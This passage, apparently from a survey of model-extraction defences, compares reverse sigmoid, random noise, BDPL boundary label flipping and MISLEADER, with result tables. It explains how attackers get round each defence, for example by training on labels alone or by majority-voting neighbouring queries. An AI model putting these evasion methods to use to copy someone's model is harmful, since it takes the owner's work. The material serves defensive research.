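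The comparison was with random noise that kept the classes in the same order. The attacker made 19,200 queries and trained a copy on the probabilities it received. Agreement is the share of test examples on which the copy and the original network choose the same class. STL-10 is another set of photographs, and IMDB is a set of film reviews.

| Data | Original accuracy | Protected accuracy | Accuracy of copy, reverse sigmoid | Agreement, no defence | Agreement, random noise | Agreement, reverse sigmoid |
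|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 68% | 93% | 87% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 87% | 66% | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 73% | 36% | 82% | 46% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 43% | 2% | 48% | 23% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 51% | 31% | 62% | 55% | 37% |
| IMDB | 81% | 81% | 60% | 84% | 76% | 60% |

At this number of queries, random noise had no effect on the copied model on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it did almost as much damage as the reverse sigmoid. The noise is also restricted because it must keep the classes in order, so its errors do not necessarily average to zero.

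An attacker can counter both defences simply by ignoring the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained only on the protected network's top labels reached 78% agreement, close to the 82% reached without any defence. More complex attacks did much worse. Building the same distortion into the copy gave 10% agreement, and training a second network to undo it gave 22%.

Lee and colleagues accept that a defence that always keeps the correct top label can do no better than limit the attacker to labels alone. The attacker then needs more queries. Reaching 78% agreement on CIFAR-10 took 19,200 queries with labels alone, four times as many as with undistorted probabilities. On MNIST, it took about 64 times as many. *Model-Guardian* (2025) also uses deceptive predictions that preserve the relationships between classes, and reports that they cut the accuracy of copies by 19% to 35% across six attacks.

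### Flipping labels near the boundary

To hinder an attacker who uses only labels, the owner has to change some of the labels the model returns. In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed changing labels only near the decision boundary, where they reveal most about the model and where, the researchers argue, ordinary users send few queries. Their boundary differentially private layer works on classifiers with two classes.

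1. The server checks whether it has seen the query before. If so, it returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, it moves each input feature up and down by a distance Δ and checks whether the label changes.
3. If no label changes, it returns the true label.
4. If any label changes, the query is close to the boundary. The server flips the true label with a fixed probability, returns the result and stores it.

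A setting called ε controls how often labels are flipped. At ε = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the label is right 53.5% of the time. The check in step 2 adds two model runs per feature, or 226 runs per query on a mushroom data set with 113 features.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on logistic regression and a small neural network, using the mushroom data and census data. Near the decision boundary, the defence lowered agreement between the copy and the original by up to 12%. Agreement there was 5% to 7% lower than with uniform random flipping when both methods had the same effect on overall agreement. In three of the four tests, more than 80% of the answers remained unchanged after 20,000 queries.

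A defence that randomly flips labels in a protected zone around the decision boundary is claimed to stop an attacker from locating the boundary within that zone, however many queries she sends. The proof shows only that two altered answers reveal almost nothing about whether their true labels match. This doesn't establish the claim, because she can combine many more answers. The defence stores its answers, so repeating a query returns the same one, but she can send slightly different queries, and each answer is independently kept or flipped. If each answer is right 53.5% of the time, a majority vote over about 1,100 neighbouring queries gives the true label with 99% confidence.

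In the experiments, agreement stopped rising after 5,000 to 20,000 queries, which Zheng and colleagues took as evidence of an upper limit. But their attack didn't pool neighbouring answers in this way. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) reports an extraction rate of nearly 90% against this defence when the attacker sends many queries. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) describes an adaptive attack on models with this general kind of protection. It proposes a defence that estimates how much of the model each user has extracted and adjusts the noise accordingly.

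### Replacing the model instead of adding noise

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original model with three networks of different designs and averages their probabilities, without adding random noise. Each network trains against a simulated attacker. The network learns to match the original model and the true labels on ordinary images. On cropped, recoloured and otherwise altered images, which stand in for the attacker's queries, it learns to give answers that the simulated attacker's copy fails to match.

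They tested the defence on a ResNet-34 against attackers who generate their own query images. For comparison, they also tested random noise that could change the probabilities by a total of up to 1. All the copies in the next table are ResNet-18 networks.

| Accuracy | No defence | Random noise | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the service | 94.9% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, copy from probabilities | 87.4% | 84.3% | 40.7% |
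| CIFAR-10, copy from labels | 84.7% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100, the service | 76.7% | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, copy from probabilities | 58.7% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100, copy from labels | 72.6% | 72.4% | 55.8% |

Random noise lowered the accuracy of copies by less than one percentage point when the attacker used labels, and by three points when the attacker used CIFAR-10 probabilities. It lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-100, probably because most of the 100 probabilities are tiny compared with the noise. MISLEADER lowered the copies' accuracy much more than random noise in every case. It also made the service slightly more accurate, because the service then averages three networks.

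The label-only attack again recovered much of the accuracy that the defence took away. On CIFAR-10 its copy reached 71% accuracy using 8 million queries, while the attack on probabilities used 20 million. Cheng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. When they defended the service with a single network, copies were most accurate if they had the same design as that network, so an attacker who knew about MISLEADER could try training a copy made of the same three designs it uses.
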